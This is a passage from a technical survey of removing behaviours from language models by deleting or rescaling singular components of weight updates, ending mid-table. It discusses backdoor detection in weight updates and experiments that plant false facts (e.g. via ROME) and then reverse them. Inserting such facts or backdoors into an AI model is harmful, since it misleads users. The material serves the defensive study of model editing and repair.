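The sum of gradients is also only an approximation of ΔW. The errors δ shrink as the model learns the shared property, so that property's contribution to ΔW stops growing. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which generally raises its rank. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B and gives ΔW = −ηGAᵀA for a gradient G. If G has rank one, this keeps its output direction but replaces its input direction v with AᵀAv, which has little overlap with v when A is random and has few rows. Later steps also train A and can correct this. The full fine-tuning updates that Altaf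 measured were much less concentrated than a rank-one update would be.

### How strong the shared part must be

Random-matrix theory gives a precise answer for the simple model ΔW = X + θuvᵀ. Here X is an n × n matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1/n, and it represents everything unrelated to the behaviour. When n is large, the singular values of X fill the range from 0 to 2. The signal θuvᵀ has strength θ and directions u and v chosen independently of X.

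Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived what happens to the largest singular value of the sum as n grows. If θ is at most 1, it stays at 2, and its singular vectors have no overlap with u and v in the limit. If θ exceeds 1, an outlier appears at

σ = θ + 1/θ,

and its squared overlap with the true direction, on both the input and the output side, is

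1 − 1/θ².

For θ = 2, the outlier lies at 2.5 and the squared overlap is 0.75, so each measured direction is 30° from the true one. The measured strength, σ = 2.5, is larger than θ because the noise adds to it. An editor who knows the noise level can recover θ as (σ + √(σ² − 4))/2, which gives 2 here.

The same formulas show how well component deletion would work here. Before the edit, the connection from v to u, measured as uᵀ(X + θuvᵀ)v, is close to θ. Deleting the outlier reduces it by (θ + 1/θ)(1 − 1/θ²) to 1/θ³, or 1/θ⁴ of its original value.

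| Signal strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap | Signal left after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 1% |

An edit can remove most of the signal and still change other connections. At θ = 2, only about 56% (0.75²) of the squared size of the deleted component lies on the connection from v to u, and the other 44% lies on other connections.

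A signal can pass the threshold without dominating the matrix's entries or its energy. With n = 4,096 and θ = 2, a typical entry of the signal is 32 times smaller than a typical entry of the noise, and the signal makes up about 0.1% of the matrix's energy. The SVD can still find the signal because all of its energy is in one direction, while the noise is spread over thousands.

This sudden change at a threshold is usually called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), they studied covariance matrices computed from M samples of N variables, with M/N = γ², where all but a few of the true eigenvalues equal 1. The largest measured eigenvalue separates from the rest only if a true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + 1/γ. They proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold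 for real data. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) rederives the version for symmetric noise, with the same threshold of 1 and the outlier at the same place.

The threshold of 1 is specific to this kind of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also give a general formula for computing the threshold from the noise's singular values. If these all equal 1, as in a random rotation, any positive θ produces an outlier.

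The rest of a trained matrix isn't pure noise either. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), a study of the training algorithm Muon, placed only 2.9 to 6.3% of singular directions in the outlying band, yet the remaining bulk aligned positively with its reference in every matrix. A behaviour could therefore lie in the bulk, where the SVD doesn't single it out.

### Whether the direction appears in the full weights

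The argument so far applies to ΔW alone. Someone who has only the fine-tuned model must find the new direction in W₀ + ΔW, where the original weights W₀ act as the noise.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tested the general formula in this setting. They scaled each of 18 LoRA adapters, trained on seven models, up and down and recorded the strength at which an intruder dimension appeared in a layer. An intruder dimension is one of the layer's top ten singular vectors that has a cosine below 0.5 with every original singular vector.

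The formula predicted this strength within a factor of two on 82% of layers. Giving every layer the median measured threshold of its adapter did just as well (83%), so this is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, although the median method requires the measurements in advance. The formula's rank correlation with the measured thresholds was 0.66, slightly below the 0.72 for a cruder rule based on the largest singular value of W₀. Combining two versions of the formula, one of which ignores isolated large singular values of W₀, raised the share of layers within a factor of two to 98%. Intruders typically appeared at about 67% to 83% of the predicted strength, so trained updates are not randomly oriented relative to the original weights, contrary to the formula's assumption.

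At normal strength, the rank-256 adapters had intruders in anywhere from 0% of layers (OLMo-2) to 91% (Mistral). Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer. The direction learned in full fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to appear as a new dominant component of W, even if it dominates ΔW. This fits Zhong and Raghunathan's finding that ΔW revealed backdoors more reliably than the raw weights.

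### Near-equal singular values mix their directions

An outlier can still have the wrong direction if another singular value lies close to it. For example, a matrix with rows (5.05, 0) and (0, 4.95) might produce an unwanted behaviour through its first component and a useful ability through its second. Adding 0.05 to both zero entries disturbs the matrix by about 1% of its singular values.

The singular directions turn by an angle φ with tan 2φ = 2 · 0.05/(5.05 − 4.95) = 1, so φ = 22.5°. Deleting the dominant component of the disturbed matrix leaves a matrix with rows (0.72, −1.74) and (−1.74, 4.21). The edit removes 86% of the behaviour's connection and 15% of the ability's, and creates two new connections of −1.74 between them.

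With singular values of 7 and 3, the same disturbance turns the directions by only 0.7°. If the two singular values were equal, the disturbance would turn the directions by 45° however small it was, and each new component would be an equal mixture of the old ones.

Wedin's theorem, the analogue for singular vectors of the Davis–Kahan theorem for eigenvectors, limits this rotation for any disturbance E. In the form used by *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016), the relevant gap δ is the disturbed matrix's top singular value minus the original matrix's second one. If δ is positive, the angle between the old and new top directions satisfies

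sin φ ≤ ‖E‖/δ,

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. In the example with the narrow gap, the bound is 0.41 and the actual sine is 0.38.

Wedin's bound covers the worst case. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) notes that this case occurs only when the disturbance and the matrix interact in a special way. For the signal with θ = 2 in random noise, the bound on the sine of the angle is 2/2.5 = 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 53°, while the actual angle is 30°.

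Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived bounds that use only the spectral gaps of the original matrix. For a single eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, the bound is sin φ ≤ 2‖E‖/gap, where the gap is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. This gives 0.025 for the wide-gap example and 1, which is no restriction, for the narrow-gap one. Such bounds may have little practical use on real weights. Xie and Alanwar planned to use Wedin's theorem to limit how far LoRA rotates the original directions, but the bound was uninformative for the spectra they measured.

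As with exactly equal singular values, only the plane that the directions span is stable, provided the other singular values are far away. *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (2026) therefore states its results for such subspaces. An editor can reliably delete the whole subspace, but cannot separate a behaviour from an ability when both lie inside it.

In a real model, the disturbance includes the order of the training examples, the random starting values of an adapter and everything else the model learned. Fine-tuning again with a different random seed, or on half the data, directly tests how much the direction depends on these factors.

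### Behaviours that do not fit one component

The SVD always produces orthogonal singular directions, whether or not the model stores anything in orthogonal directions. For example, suppose ΔW contains two behaviours of strength 1. Their output directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their input directions are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. The singular values are then 1.22 and 0.71, and the dominant output direction is (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two behaviours equally. Deleting it removes 75% of each behaviour's response to its own input.

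The mixture is equal at any angle other than 90°, so storing features in *almost* orthogonal directions does not prevent it, but a difference in strength does. If the first behaviour has strength 3, the dominant output direction is about 10° from that behaviour's own direction. Superposition is therefore a serious objection for behaviours of ordinary strength, but less so for one much stronger than everything else in the same matrix.

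A behaviour may also lie along several directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend their theorem to a factor with k directions, where a gap in the singular values is supposed to reveal k. In their experiments, they found a gap after the first singular value and used one direction. If a behaviour takes different forms in different contexts, such as mockery in one and threats in another, its gradients may differ in both δ and x, in which case one outer product cannot represent them all.

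The gradient argument implies that there are copies in other layers too. Each trained matrix has its own input x and error δ for each token, so examples that share a property leave a shared outer product in every one of these matrices. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore extract a pair of directions from every matrix that has an adapter. Later layers may also compensate for a deletion.

Their method discards the first adapter and trains a new one, rather than deleting these directions from the fine-tuned model. At each training step, it removes from every gradient the part that would change uᵀWv, the strength of the connection from v to u. This keeps the connection close to its original value, because the original model may have used the direction for legitimate purposes. In an edit without retraining, subtracting a component of ΔW largely preserves any such use, while projecting the direction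 out of W does not.

Finally, the behaviour may depend non-linearly on a direction. Suppose a later layer produces insults when the amount of u in its input is close to zero and suppresses them when the amount is large, whether positive or negative. If one component supplies all of that amount, deleting the component always sets the amount to zero, so the model produces insults for every input.

### Why features might align with singular vectors

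The objection from superposition assumes that training leaves features in arbitrary directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines whether training could instead align features with singular vectors. It studies the matrix Ω = W_QᵀW_K, the product of an attention head's "query" and "key" matrices, which the head uses to select earlier tokens. For the current token's vector r and an earlier token's vector s, the head computes a score rᵀΩs. The higher this score is relative to other tokens' scores, the more the head draws on the earlier token. Each singular component σuvᵀ of Ω adds σ(uᵀr)(vᵀs) to the score, so it responds to a pair of directions, one for each token's vector.

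The first experiment used a small model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. It was trained both to reconstruct the features from the token vectors and to attend whenever one particular feature was in the current token and another was in the earlier one. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors matched the two features. Those two features had also become orthogonal to all the others, which remained in superposition among themselves.

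The same happened with 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. Stronger pairs corresponded to the components with larger singular values. Franco and colleagues suggest that singular vectors first move towards the most important features, and that the features then become orthogonal because this reduces reconstruction error.

Their theorems give conditions for each step. The first three hold the features fixed and train Ω to reproduce the attention of a "teacher" matrix that responds to a single feature pair, x₁ and y₁. Each token is a sum of features that are present independently with probability p. The optimal matrix is then

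Ω = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

where Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all features of the current token, and Σ_Y is the same for the earlier token. The teacher has rank one by definition, so the theorem shows that training recovers such a matrix, not that real heads are trained towards one.

The singular vectors equal x₁ and y₁ if the features are isotropic, meaning that they spread out evenly in all directions and Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix. Otherwise, the vector that best detects a feature tilts away from the feature's own direction, which reduces interference from the other features. Franco and colleagues bound this tilt for small deviations from isotropy. If both matrices deviate from a multiple of the identity by 5%, the singular vectors are guaranteed to lie within about 15° of the features. Their formula gives no guarantee once both deviations exceed about 11%.

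The fourth theorem fixes Ω and lets the features vary. If one pair is already aligned, a penalty on overlap makes the features of a second pair orthogonal to it, provided this does not worsen the attention. The theorem covers only two pairs, and the evidence for more than two comes from the small models.

In those models, with four pairs of interest, alignment was nearly perfect as long as each feature was present in at least about 7% of tokens. At 4%, only two pairs matched their expected singular vectors, and at 2% only one did. Franco and colleagues explain that such pairs occur too rarely for the model to learn them. This could matter for behaviours that appear only after an unusual phrase. When a head had fewer dimensions than pairs, the strongest pairs kept their own components and the weakest shared the component with the smallest singular value.

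In real language models the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, a few components should account for a head's preference for a token. In Pythia-160M, they examined 12 heads on one prompt that requires the model to name the right person. Typically one to four of a head's 64 components were enough to reach the full preference score. This count can understate the number involved, because positive and negative contributions may cancel. They also used a second measure of concentration that avoids this problem. The concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it is not just a result of a few large singular values. GPT-2 also needed few components in most cases.

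Often, the components that contributed most had some of the smallest singular values in their head. So even if alignment is real, it is no reason to delete the dominant component in particular. Ω also determines only which positions a head attends to. The theorems do not cover the OV and MLP matrices, which people edit more often.

### The assumptions behind a single deletion

Deleting one singular component removes one behaviour, and only that behaviour, if the following assumptions hold at least approximately. Each assumption is followed by a sign that it has failed.

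1. Linear encoding: the behaviour becomes more likely as the amount of one direction grows. If the rate of the behaviour first falls and then rises again as the editor increases the strength setting α from 0 to 1, the relation is not of this kind.
2. One dimension: a single direction carries every form of the behaviour. This has failed if deletion stops some forms but not others, and the remaining ones depend on a second component of the same matrix.
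3. Alignment with a singular vector: the direction that carries the behaviour is one that the SVD returns. A direction found from activations or gradients that overlaps moderately with many singular vectors, and strongly with none, points to failure.
4. Spectral gap: the component's singular value is far enough from its neighbours for its direction to be stable. If a second training run with another random seed gives a different direction but the same plane or larger subspace, the gap is too small.
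5. Selective input: inputs unrelated to the behaviour have little of v in them. The average of (vᵀx)² shows a failure if it is about as large on ordinary prompts as on prompts that trigger the behaviour.
6. No other use of the direction: the model does not need the component for anything worth keeping. Failure may show up in a related ability, for example if a model that has stopped insulting people can no longer recognise insults in a text.
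7. No duplicate elsewhere: no other matrix produces the behaviour independently. If the rate hardly changes after the deletion but drops when the editor also deletes matching components in other layers, there were duplicates.

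## Reading behaviours from the singular vectors of trained models

Examining trained models is the most direct way to check whether singular components match behaviours. The SVD doesn't show what a component does, so an editor needs to label it before deciding whether to delete it. The quickest method is to label a component by the words it makes more likely. Slower methods use the texts that activate the component or its effect on a task, and they can produce different labels.

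### From a direction to a list of words

Vocabulary projection multiplies an output direction u by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The direction's label is whatever the highest-scoring tokens have in common. The method doesn't require prompts or running the model.

A small example has a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose rows in W_U are (1, 0) for "fire", (−1, 0) for "ice" and (0, 1) for "the". The output direction u = (1, 0) then gives these tokens the scores 1, −1 and 0. With σ = 2 and an input for which vᵀx = 1.5, the component adds 3 to the score of "fire" and subtracts 3 from the score of "ice". With vᵀx = −1.5, it does the opposite. A reader therefore has to look at both ends of the list of tokens ranked by score, and the list does not show which prompts make vᵀx positive and which make it negative.

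An OV matrix has word lists for both u and v, an MLP output matrix only for u, and an MLP input matrix only for v. A missing list for v is a serious gap for editing, since v determines which inputs a deletion affects. Papers also differ on whether the left or right singular vectors are on the input side. *From Weights to Concepts* uses row vectors, so its left singular vectors are the directions a head reads and its right singular vectors are the directions it writes.

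*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the unembedding matrix, whose output directions are already lists of token scores that no later layer can change. For any other matrix, the projection assumes that vectors inside the network already have the same form as the final vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) names this assumption as the method's main limitation. It is more plausible in some layers than in others. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of single neurons, used layers 18 and 22 of a Llama model because the residual stream there is most closely aligned with the unembedding matrix. An unreadable list from an early layer may only mean that the projection does not work there.

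### Themes in GPT-2

Millidge and Black (2022) applied vocabulary projection to GPT-2, a 2019 family of language models that are small by current standards. They examined the OV matrices of attention heads and both MLP matrices, mostly in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. One head near the end of the network had separate components for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had separate components for the unrelated themes of frost, rain, killing and dogs. A few heads gave mostly unreadable lists. Matrices of random numbers produced no themes, so the projection alone does not create them.

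The dominant component was usually an exception, with the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. Deleting the dominant component of a raw weight matrix to remove a behaviour would often remove a general preference for common words instead. Decomposing ΔW, as in experiments with planted behaviours, should avoid some of this.

To measure how common readable components are, Millidge and Black hand-labelled singular directions of the MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium. They read 40 directions in each of the 24 layers, 960 in all, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists that clearly mixed several. The interpretable share rose almost steadily with depth. Directions in the middle of the ranking were interpretable most often, and the first and the weakest less often.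 They estimated that about 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers were highly interpretable.

Labelling 50 directions in every attention head by hand would have taken about 100 hours, so the researchers also had GPT-3, a larger language model, label directions automatically. They asked it what the words in each direction's list had in common, then used a second prompt to check the answer. They counted a direction as having a theme only if it passed both steps. Among the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large, the share with a theme often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. When directions were grouped by singular-value rank instead of layer, the share was about 70–80% at every rank.

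The automatic labels did not reproduce the weak first direction that the hand labels had shown, and Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency. Their prompt may explain part of the mismatch. One of the worked examples they gave GPT-3 paired a list of very common words and punctuation marks with the answer that most were prepositions. This taught GPT-3 to accept the kind of list that the human labellers had rejected.

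GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists of words, and after seeing an example about fire, it sometimes gave fire as the theme of unrelated lists. The researchers had no correct labels to test it against, and they sometimes preferred its judgement to their own. Their percentages measure how often a person or a model finds a theme in a list.

The directions may also be unstable. In the OV matrices, the singular values drop steeply over the first few components and then decline slowly up to the 64th, the last nonzero one. Most components therefore have singular values close to those of their neighbours, and another training run might divide the same themes among them differently.

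Someone editing a network usually starts with a behaviour and needs to find the component. Millidge and Black reversed the projection by converting a set of query words into a vector and searching the network for singular vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.15. Searching with words about fire returned the fire component they already knew, but also components for ice and rain, whose similarity was strongly negative. The conversion was lossy, since even a query made of a component's own top tokens gave a vector with a similarity of only about 0.5 to that component.

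### Labels from text that activates a component

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) labelled directions by what activates them. They took the three strongest components of the query-key and OV matrices of every attention head in Llama 3.2-1B. For each direction, they collected passages in which the model's internal vectors had a large amount of it, and had a language model describe what these passages shared. They then tested how well the description predicted which passages would activate the direction. The F1 score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.143 for random ones.

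In one head of layer 11, both directions of the second query-key component had descriptions. The query direction responded to words about festivals (score 0.96), and the key direction responded to months, holidays and seasonal events (score 1.00). This component lets a word such as "pumpkin" draw on an earlier mention of Halloween. A list of output words could not have revealed this, because query-key matrices only determine which tokens a head attends to. Millidge and Black had much less success with these matrices, but a component can have a function even if it has no readable word list.

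A high score does not prove that a direction has a meaningful role in the model. Cho and colleagues point out that this kind of automatic labelling also produces plausible descriptions for random features. Many singular vectors scored zero, possibly because their functions are too abstract for such descriptions. Cho and colleagues also caution that one singular vector may combine several features, or one feature may spread over several vectors. In either case, a one-sentence label is wrong even if it scores well.

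*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* gives the labelling model a direction's top 50 tokens and the texts that most activate the direction. This evidence covers both what the direction reads and what it writes, but the label is still a language model's judgement.

### Ranking components by their gradient

A component's label describes its content, not how much a task depends on it. The quantity uᵀGv, which Abbasi and colleagues used for compression, gives a quick estimate of that dependence, where G is the gradient of the loss. A negative value means strengthening the component slightly would help the task, and a positive value means weakening it slightly would.

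Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, used this score to improve LoRA adapters after training. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the SVD of each update ΔW = BA, which has 16 components.
2. Calculate uᵀGv for each component on 128 calibration examples, counting only the loss on the answers.
3. Change the singular values according to these scores, leave the directions alone, and rescale so that the sum of the singular values stays the same.

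The edits changed only the attention and MLP output matrices, a total of 1,024 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. "Hard selection" strengthens the components with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and weakens those with the smallest. The "smooth" rule does the same without sharp cut-offs. The "signed" rule strengthens or weakens each component, whichever should lower the loss. As a control, the "random" rule applies the same factors as hard selection to randomly chosen components. The tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), following precise instructions (IFEval) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), with scores in per cent.

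| Model and test | Unedited | Random | Hard selection | Smooth | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, GSM8K | 65.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Llama, IFEval | 30.5 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 31.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 78.4 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 48.8 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
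| Qwen, IFEval | 59.0 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 55.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.3 |

The signed rule produced the largest gains, 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA with Llama and 2.4 points (four of 164 problems) on HumanEval with Qwen. But it also cut Qwen's IFEval score from 59.0% to 17.3%, and to 1.7% when Tian and colleagues left out the rescaling. They suggest that the rule favoured components that lowered the loss on the calibration examples at the expense of following strict instructions. A gradient score reflects only what its loss measures, so an editor who used one to remove a behaviour would need a loss that also covers everything worth keeping.

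Tian and colleagues report improvements in seven of the eight cases, but that count uses the best of the four rules in each case, and for Qwen on IFEval the best was the random rule. The random rule uses the same factors as hard selection, so it is a fair control for it. Hard selection did better than the random rule in two cases, worse in four and equally well in two, so there is no evidence that the size of the gradient identified the right components. This may be partly because hard selection ignores the sign, and so strengthens components with large positive scores, which harm the task. The signed rule has no control of matching size, but its lead of 4.1 points over the random rule on CommonsenseQA with Llama is hard to attribute to chance.

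Tian and colleagues also compared the updates' directions across layers. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, the leading output directions of different layers were very similar, far more so than random directions would be. This is a problem for deleting a single direction, because near-duplicates would remain in other layers.

### Learning which components a task needs

A gradient only describes the effect of small changes. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) instead trained a mask, a number m between 0 and 1, for every singular component of GPT-2 small, while keeping the weights fixed. They first included the biases in the weight matrices by appending a 1 to every input. Training minimised the difference between the masked model's predictions and the original model's, plus a penalty on the sum of the masks. The masks of components that were unnecessary for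 the task moved towards 0.

The experiments used three standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". In Greater-Than, the model is given a sentence about a war or treaty that lasts from the year 1314 to the year 13.., and has to supply digits above 14. In Gender Pronoun, the model has to end a question about a named person with "he" or "she".

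| Task | Share of components kept | Approximate number | Same prediction as the original | Accuracy, masked / original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 3,200 | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 1,800 | 33% | not applicable |
| Gender Pronoun | 3.2% | 1,200 | 86% | 75% / 77% |

The numbers in the third column are calculated from the model's dimensions, which give it about 37,000 components. The shares are small, but over a thousand components remained for even the simplest task. Agreement on Greater-Than was only 33%, but many different endings are correct there, so a changed prediction may still be correct.

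In the OV and MLP matrices, a low mask shows that a component does not carry the difference between two similar prompts with different answers. The model may still need the component, because Ahmad and colleagues fed the masked part activations from the other prompt instead of deleting it, so it still contributed to the output. A mask of zero removed the component entirely only in the query-key matrices.

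According to Ahmad and colleagues, the learned selection matched the original predictions much better than an equally simple choice of the largest components, or a random choice. The main text gives no figures for this comparison, but the individual components show that size is a poor guide to which ones matter. For Gender Pronoun, the largest singular value among those they list, 22.07, belongs to the dominant component of a head in the last layer. Its word list is clearly feminine ("herself", "Her", "her", "hers", "She"), yet its mask was almost zero. The average amount of its input direction was 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women. It therefore pushed towards feminine words by about 17 (σ times the amount) in both cases, with a difference of only 0.4.

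A component in another head also favoured "her" and "she", with a singular value of 9.15. Its average amount was −0.273 on prompts about men and 0.652 on prompts about women, a difference of about 8.5 after multiplying by the singular value, and its mask was 1. Someone choosing which component to delete by size and word list would pick the first one. Deleting that component would lower the scores of feminine words on every prompt, but the model would still distinguish men from women through the second.

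Several components that the task needed were dominant in their own matrix, while others ranked 24th or 31st. In the query-key matrices, the top component often had a general function. In one head that matters for identifying indirect objects, it responded to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other token. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in other heads and tasks. This pattern resembles the frequency components that Millidge and Black found. It also fits the earlier finding by Franco and colleagues that some of the weakest query-key components contribute most to attention.

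Components within a single head can also duplicate one another. In one head used for Greater-Than, five components with a mask of 1 attended mostly to the year digits that matter for the comparison. A sixth did so on 91% of prompts but had a mask near zero. Examined one at a time, each would look like the head's only component for years, but deleting any one of them would leave the others in place.

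### Changing a labelled component

These labels don't establish that a component causes a behaviour. Establishing that requires changing the component and measuring what happens. When Cho and colleagues set the festival component's singular value to zero, the attention from "pumpkin" to the earlier Halloween passage weakened, as expected from the component's label. This result confirms what the component does inside its head but doesn't show whether the model's output depends on it.

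Millidge and Black deleted one component at a time from an OV matrix near the end of GPT-2 medium and measured the model's output on a prompt that strongly cued the word "fire". Deleting the fire component lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting other components did, while deleting the ice component raised it.

The rise suggests that the ice component had been suppressing "fire" on this prompt. So an edit aimed at one word can make an opposite word more likely, even though the two have different components.

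Millidge and Black took the result as evidence that the edit was specific across the whole network. This evidence is rather thin, because they compared the effects of several deletions on only one word, which the prompt already made likely. Showing specificity also requires measuring how deleting the fire component affects unrelated prompts. The head's position also contributed to the result, since a component close to the output has few later layers that could alter or replace its contribution.

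Even under these favourable conditions, a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attributed this to processing being spread over many layers and heads. They proposed combining several deletions but did not test whether this would work.

Ahmad and colleagues changed several components at once, without deleting them. For the gender components with high masks, they replaced the amount of each input direction with its average on prompts about the other gender, and added the resulting change to the final vector. This switched 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". A complete switch in both directions required multiplying the singular values by five, which pushes the model well outside its normal range, though they describe the control over pronouns as perfect. At normal strength, swapping only the masculine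 components switched 8.9% of the "he" predictions, and swapping only the feminine ones switched 2.8% of the "she" predictions. Even the choice between two pronouns depended on several components in different heads.

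## Experiments with planted behaviours

When researchers plant a behaviour, they know what it is, when it should appear and what the model did before, so they can check whether a spectral edit removes the behaviour and whether it restores the original model.

### Reversing a rank-one fact edit

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the most favourable case for component deletion. It inserts one fact, such as the false claim that the Greek army has its headquarters in Glasgow, by adding a rank-one matrix to a single MLP output matrix W. Let k be the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject's name, and let t be an output that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

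W′ = W + (t − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C is the second-moment matrix of the layer's usual inputs. For the input k, the formula gives W′k = t. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small for inputs that occur often.

The weight difference ΔW therefore has exactly one component, which anyone with the original weights can subtract. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse such edits without the original weights. They took the SVD of the edited matrix W′ and deleted its strongest components, assuming the inserted fact would be among them. They tested 310 single edits, ten from each of 31 kinds of fact, on four models. In the table, "restored" is the percentage of edits for which the next token matched the original model's, and "still edited" is the percentage for which it matched the edited model's.

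| Components deleted | GPT2-XL: restored / still edited | GPT-J: restored / still edited | Llama 3 8B: restored / still edited | Qwen2.5 7B: restored / still edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 1 / 100 |
| 1 | 87 / 7 | 32 / 61 | 5 / 95 | 32 / 63 |
| 2 | 88 / 5 | 73 / 7 | 28 / 66 | 52 / 43 |
| 5 | 91 / 2 | 77 / 3 | 67 / 20 | 57 / 34 |
| 15 | 94 / 1 | 79 / 2 | 80 / 6 | 63 / 25 |

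Deleting the dominant component was nearly enough to remove the false facts from GPT2-XL. In Llama 3, the same deletion left 95% of them in place, and getting below 10% required deleting about ten components. Qwen2.5 still gave the false answer in a quarter of cases after 15 deletions.

The difference between the models follows from how well the dominant component matches the inserted matrix. Youssef and colleagues compared the rows of the two matrices and found a cosine similarity of 0.98 in GPT2-XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama 3, where the second to fourth components were more similar to the edit than the first. All rows of a rank-one matrix are multiples of one vector, so this comparison covers only one of the edit's two directions, but the results fit the success rates. The inserted matrix has rank one in every model, but in Llama 3 it apparently did not stand out enough from the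 original weights for the SVD to isolate it.

### Removing the edit is not the same as restoring the fact

The two percentages for a model don't add up to 100, because sometimes the false answer disappears but the original one doesn't return. For example, GPT2-XL originally gave the country of "National Highway 45" as "Georgia", then as "Venezuela" after the edit and "Mexico" after the deletions. Some mismatches are harmless, such as "footballer" in place of "soccer player", so the percentage restored somewhat understates the recovery. In other cases the false fact survived, as when Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

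A small example shows how this can happen. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) maps the input (1, 0) to (2, −1). If an edit is to change this output to (2, 9) and C is the identity matrix, the formula gives a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (9, 1). Its dominant input direction, (0.99, 0.16), is only 9° from (1, 0). Deleting the dominant component leaves rows (−0.26, 1.64) and (0.07, −0.42). The output for (1, 0) is now (−0.26, 0.07), so the deletion removes the planted 9 but doesn't restore the original (2, −1). In a large model, the original answer usually returns, which may be because other components and layers also carry information about the subject.

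Youssef and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited model's full next-token distribution and the original model's, which is zero when the two are identical. After 15 deletions it had fallen from 6.04 to 0.009 in GPT2-XL, from 11.57 to 0.22 in GPT-J, from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama 3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5. They used prompts about the edited facts, so these figures measure the quality of the repair but not its effect on the rest of the model.

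The evidence on side effects is more limited and covers only one of the four models. On six standard tests, including grammar, paraphrase and general knowledge, Llama 3 did about as well after 15 deletions as before. The baseline was the edited model rather than the original.

Deleting the top components also affects some unrelated text. Youssef and colleagues had models continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, with between 0 and 15 components deleted, and counted the different continuations of each passage. A count of 1 means that no deletion changed the continuation. In unedited models, the average was 1.37 for GPT-J and 1.36 for Llama 3, so the deletions changed the continuation of at most 37 of the 100 passages. After a fact edit, the averages were 2.46 and 1.84.

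### Many edits in the same matrix

Someone repairing a model may want to remove one false fact and keep useful edits. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted 100 facts into a model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. They suspected a single component can hold information about several facts, which would make deleting whole components too crude.

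Their method keeps the dominant components but multiplies each entry of their vectors u and v by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It then rescales each vector to its original length and leaves σ unchanged, so weakening some entries strengthens the others. On prompts about the selected facts, training pushes the output towards that of a model without any of the dominant components, which stands in for the unavailable original. Training also tries to change the layer's output as little as possible at tokens other than the last one of the subject's name. The method needs a list of the facts to reverse, but not of the facts to keep.

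The table gives the results for ROME edits on CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts. "Re-editing" means overwriting the selected facts with a second editing method.

| Model | Method | Edits to keep: same answer as the edited model | Edits to reverse: same answer as the original model |
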